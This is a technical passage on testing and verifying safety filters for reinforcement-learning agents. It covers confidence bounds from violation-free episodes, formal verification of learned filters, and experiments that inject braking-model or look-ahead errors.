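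For small problems, designers can compute the return of the best safe policy, as Oh and colleagues define it. For larger ones, they can compare their agent with one whose shield knows the true probabilities. In Gravity, such an agent earned 19.86, about 11.6 points more than the agent with the adaptive shield. A difference is more informative than a ratio here because rewards can be negative.

Every test should also include a run without the filter, since a bad filter can be worse than none. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a predictive filter on a simulated cart-pole. In one setting, the system broke its limits in 68% of steps with the filter and 23% without it. They blame the filter's short planning horizon, though its simplified linear model of the cart may also have contributed.

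### What zero violations can show

Suppose a filtered agent completes 1,000 independent episodes without a violation. If the true violation rate is p per episode, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% for p = 0.3%. The test therefore excludes rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.3% remains possible, and would mean 30 crashes a day in a fleet that makes 10,000 drives a day.

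In general, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n clean episodes, or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Episodes without a violation | Highest rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

Designers would need about three million episodes without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below one in a million. A single violation in 1,000 episodes raises the upper confidence limit on that rate from 0.30% to 0.47%.

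The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble real use. A thousand drives on dry roads don't show what happens on wet ones. Steps within an episode depend on each other, so 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps don't count as a million independent tests. Training episodes are also a poor guide to the final policy, which may reach states that the agent avoided earlier.

Repeating the test until the agent passes also weakens the result. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing a single test of 1,000 episodes, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

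### Verifying a learned filter

Formal verification can cover every state in a set, including states that testing would never reach. Yin and colleagues designed a learned filter to be verified this way. They train the coefficients of a small optimisation problem, like those that predictive safety filters solve, instead of an ordinary neural network. The problem's simple structure lets designers write the filter's behaviour as equations and search for a counterexample.

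Suppose a position x must stay between −1 and 1, and the next position is x + u. The designers look for the smallest margin that the filter could leave after one step, over all permitted positions and all actions the agent could propose:

z = min over x and proposed actions of (1 − |x + u|), where u is the filter's output.

If z is zero or more, the system can never leave the set. Suppose training produces a filter that keeps the next position below 1.02 instead of 1. The error may not appear in thousands of ordinary test runs, but the search returns z = −0.02.

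For realistic filters the exact minimum is hard to find, so Yin and colleagues propose computing a lower bound. A bound of zero or more proves safety, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

Yin and colleagues tested their filter in 100 episodes for each setting and found no violations. On the cart-pole with the strongest disturbance, the system broke its limits in 85% of steps without a filter and in 9.6% with an ordinary neural-network filter. The results are encouraging, but 100 episodes without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of 3% per episode, and they report no computed certificate for the filters they trained.

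The certificate also assumes that the system is linear, its equations are known exactly and the optimisation runs until it converges. The cart-pole is nonlinear, so only testing supports its results. Verification can eliminate mistakes in the learned filter, but designers still have to check the list of failures, the model and the sensors.

### Adding errors on purpose

To find out how much error a filter can tolerate, designers could start with a problem whose maximal safe set they can compute exactly. They would remove a measured share of the safe states, or add a measured share of states from which failure is inevitable. After removing states, they should also prune any from which the agent can no longer stay in the set. They would then retrain the agent from scratch, using several random seeds for each amount of error and keeping everything else the same.

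In the car example, the true braking is 5 m/s², and the designers vary the braking value used in the filter. The shares below cover speeds up to 20 m/s and gaps up to 100 metres.

| Assumed braking | Change to the safe set | Filter starts full braking at 20 m/s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 15.4% removed | 80 m from the wall | Stops 40 m short |
| 4 m/s² | 3.8% removed | 50 m | Stops 10 m short |
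| 5 m/s² | None | 40 m | Stops at the wall |
| 6.25 m/s² | 3.1% added | 32 m | Hits the wall at 8.9 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 5.8% added | 25 m | Hits the wall at 12.2 m/s |

An error of only 3.1% makes the car crash every time the agent drives at 20 m/s until the filter intervenes, whereas removing a similar share of states from the safe set only makes the car take somewhat longer. Designers should therefore also record how often the agent visits the altered states. An agent rewarded for speed will often visit the edge of the safe set, while a slow one may never reach the states affected by the error. The agent may also learn from crashes to avoid those states, so violations could be frequent in training and rare afterwards.

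No published study seems to have repeated training after removing a measured share of states from a safe set or wrongly adding a measured share to it. Oh and colleagues come fairly close by comparing a rollout filter with an error-prone learned one, but the two filters differ in more than the size of their errors.

The nearest equivalent is a test by Brorholt and colleagues, who varied how many steps ahead their shield checked and trained 100 agents for each setting. A shield that checks fewer steps admits states in which the danger lies beyond the last step it checks.

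| Look-ahead | Gravity, unsafe episodes | Gravity, reward | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Crossroads, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 47.1% | 24.61 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 25 steps | 21.5% | 22.16 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 75 steps | 6.9% | 13.55 | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| 200 steps | 1.5% | 1.24 | 0.0% | 5.12 |

In Gravity, safety improved steadily as the look-ahead grew, but reward fell. In Crossroads, where each road takes 100 steps, extending the look-ahead from 6 to 75 steps changed nothing, but at 100 steps the agent switched to the safe road. A designer who tried only the shorter settings would have concluded that the look-ahead didn't matter. Brorholt and colleagues didn't measure how many dangerous states each setting admitted, so their results don't show what share of errors is tolerable.
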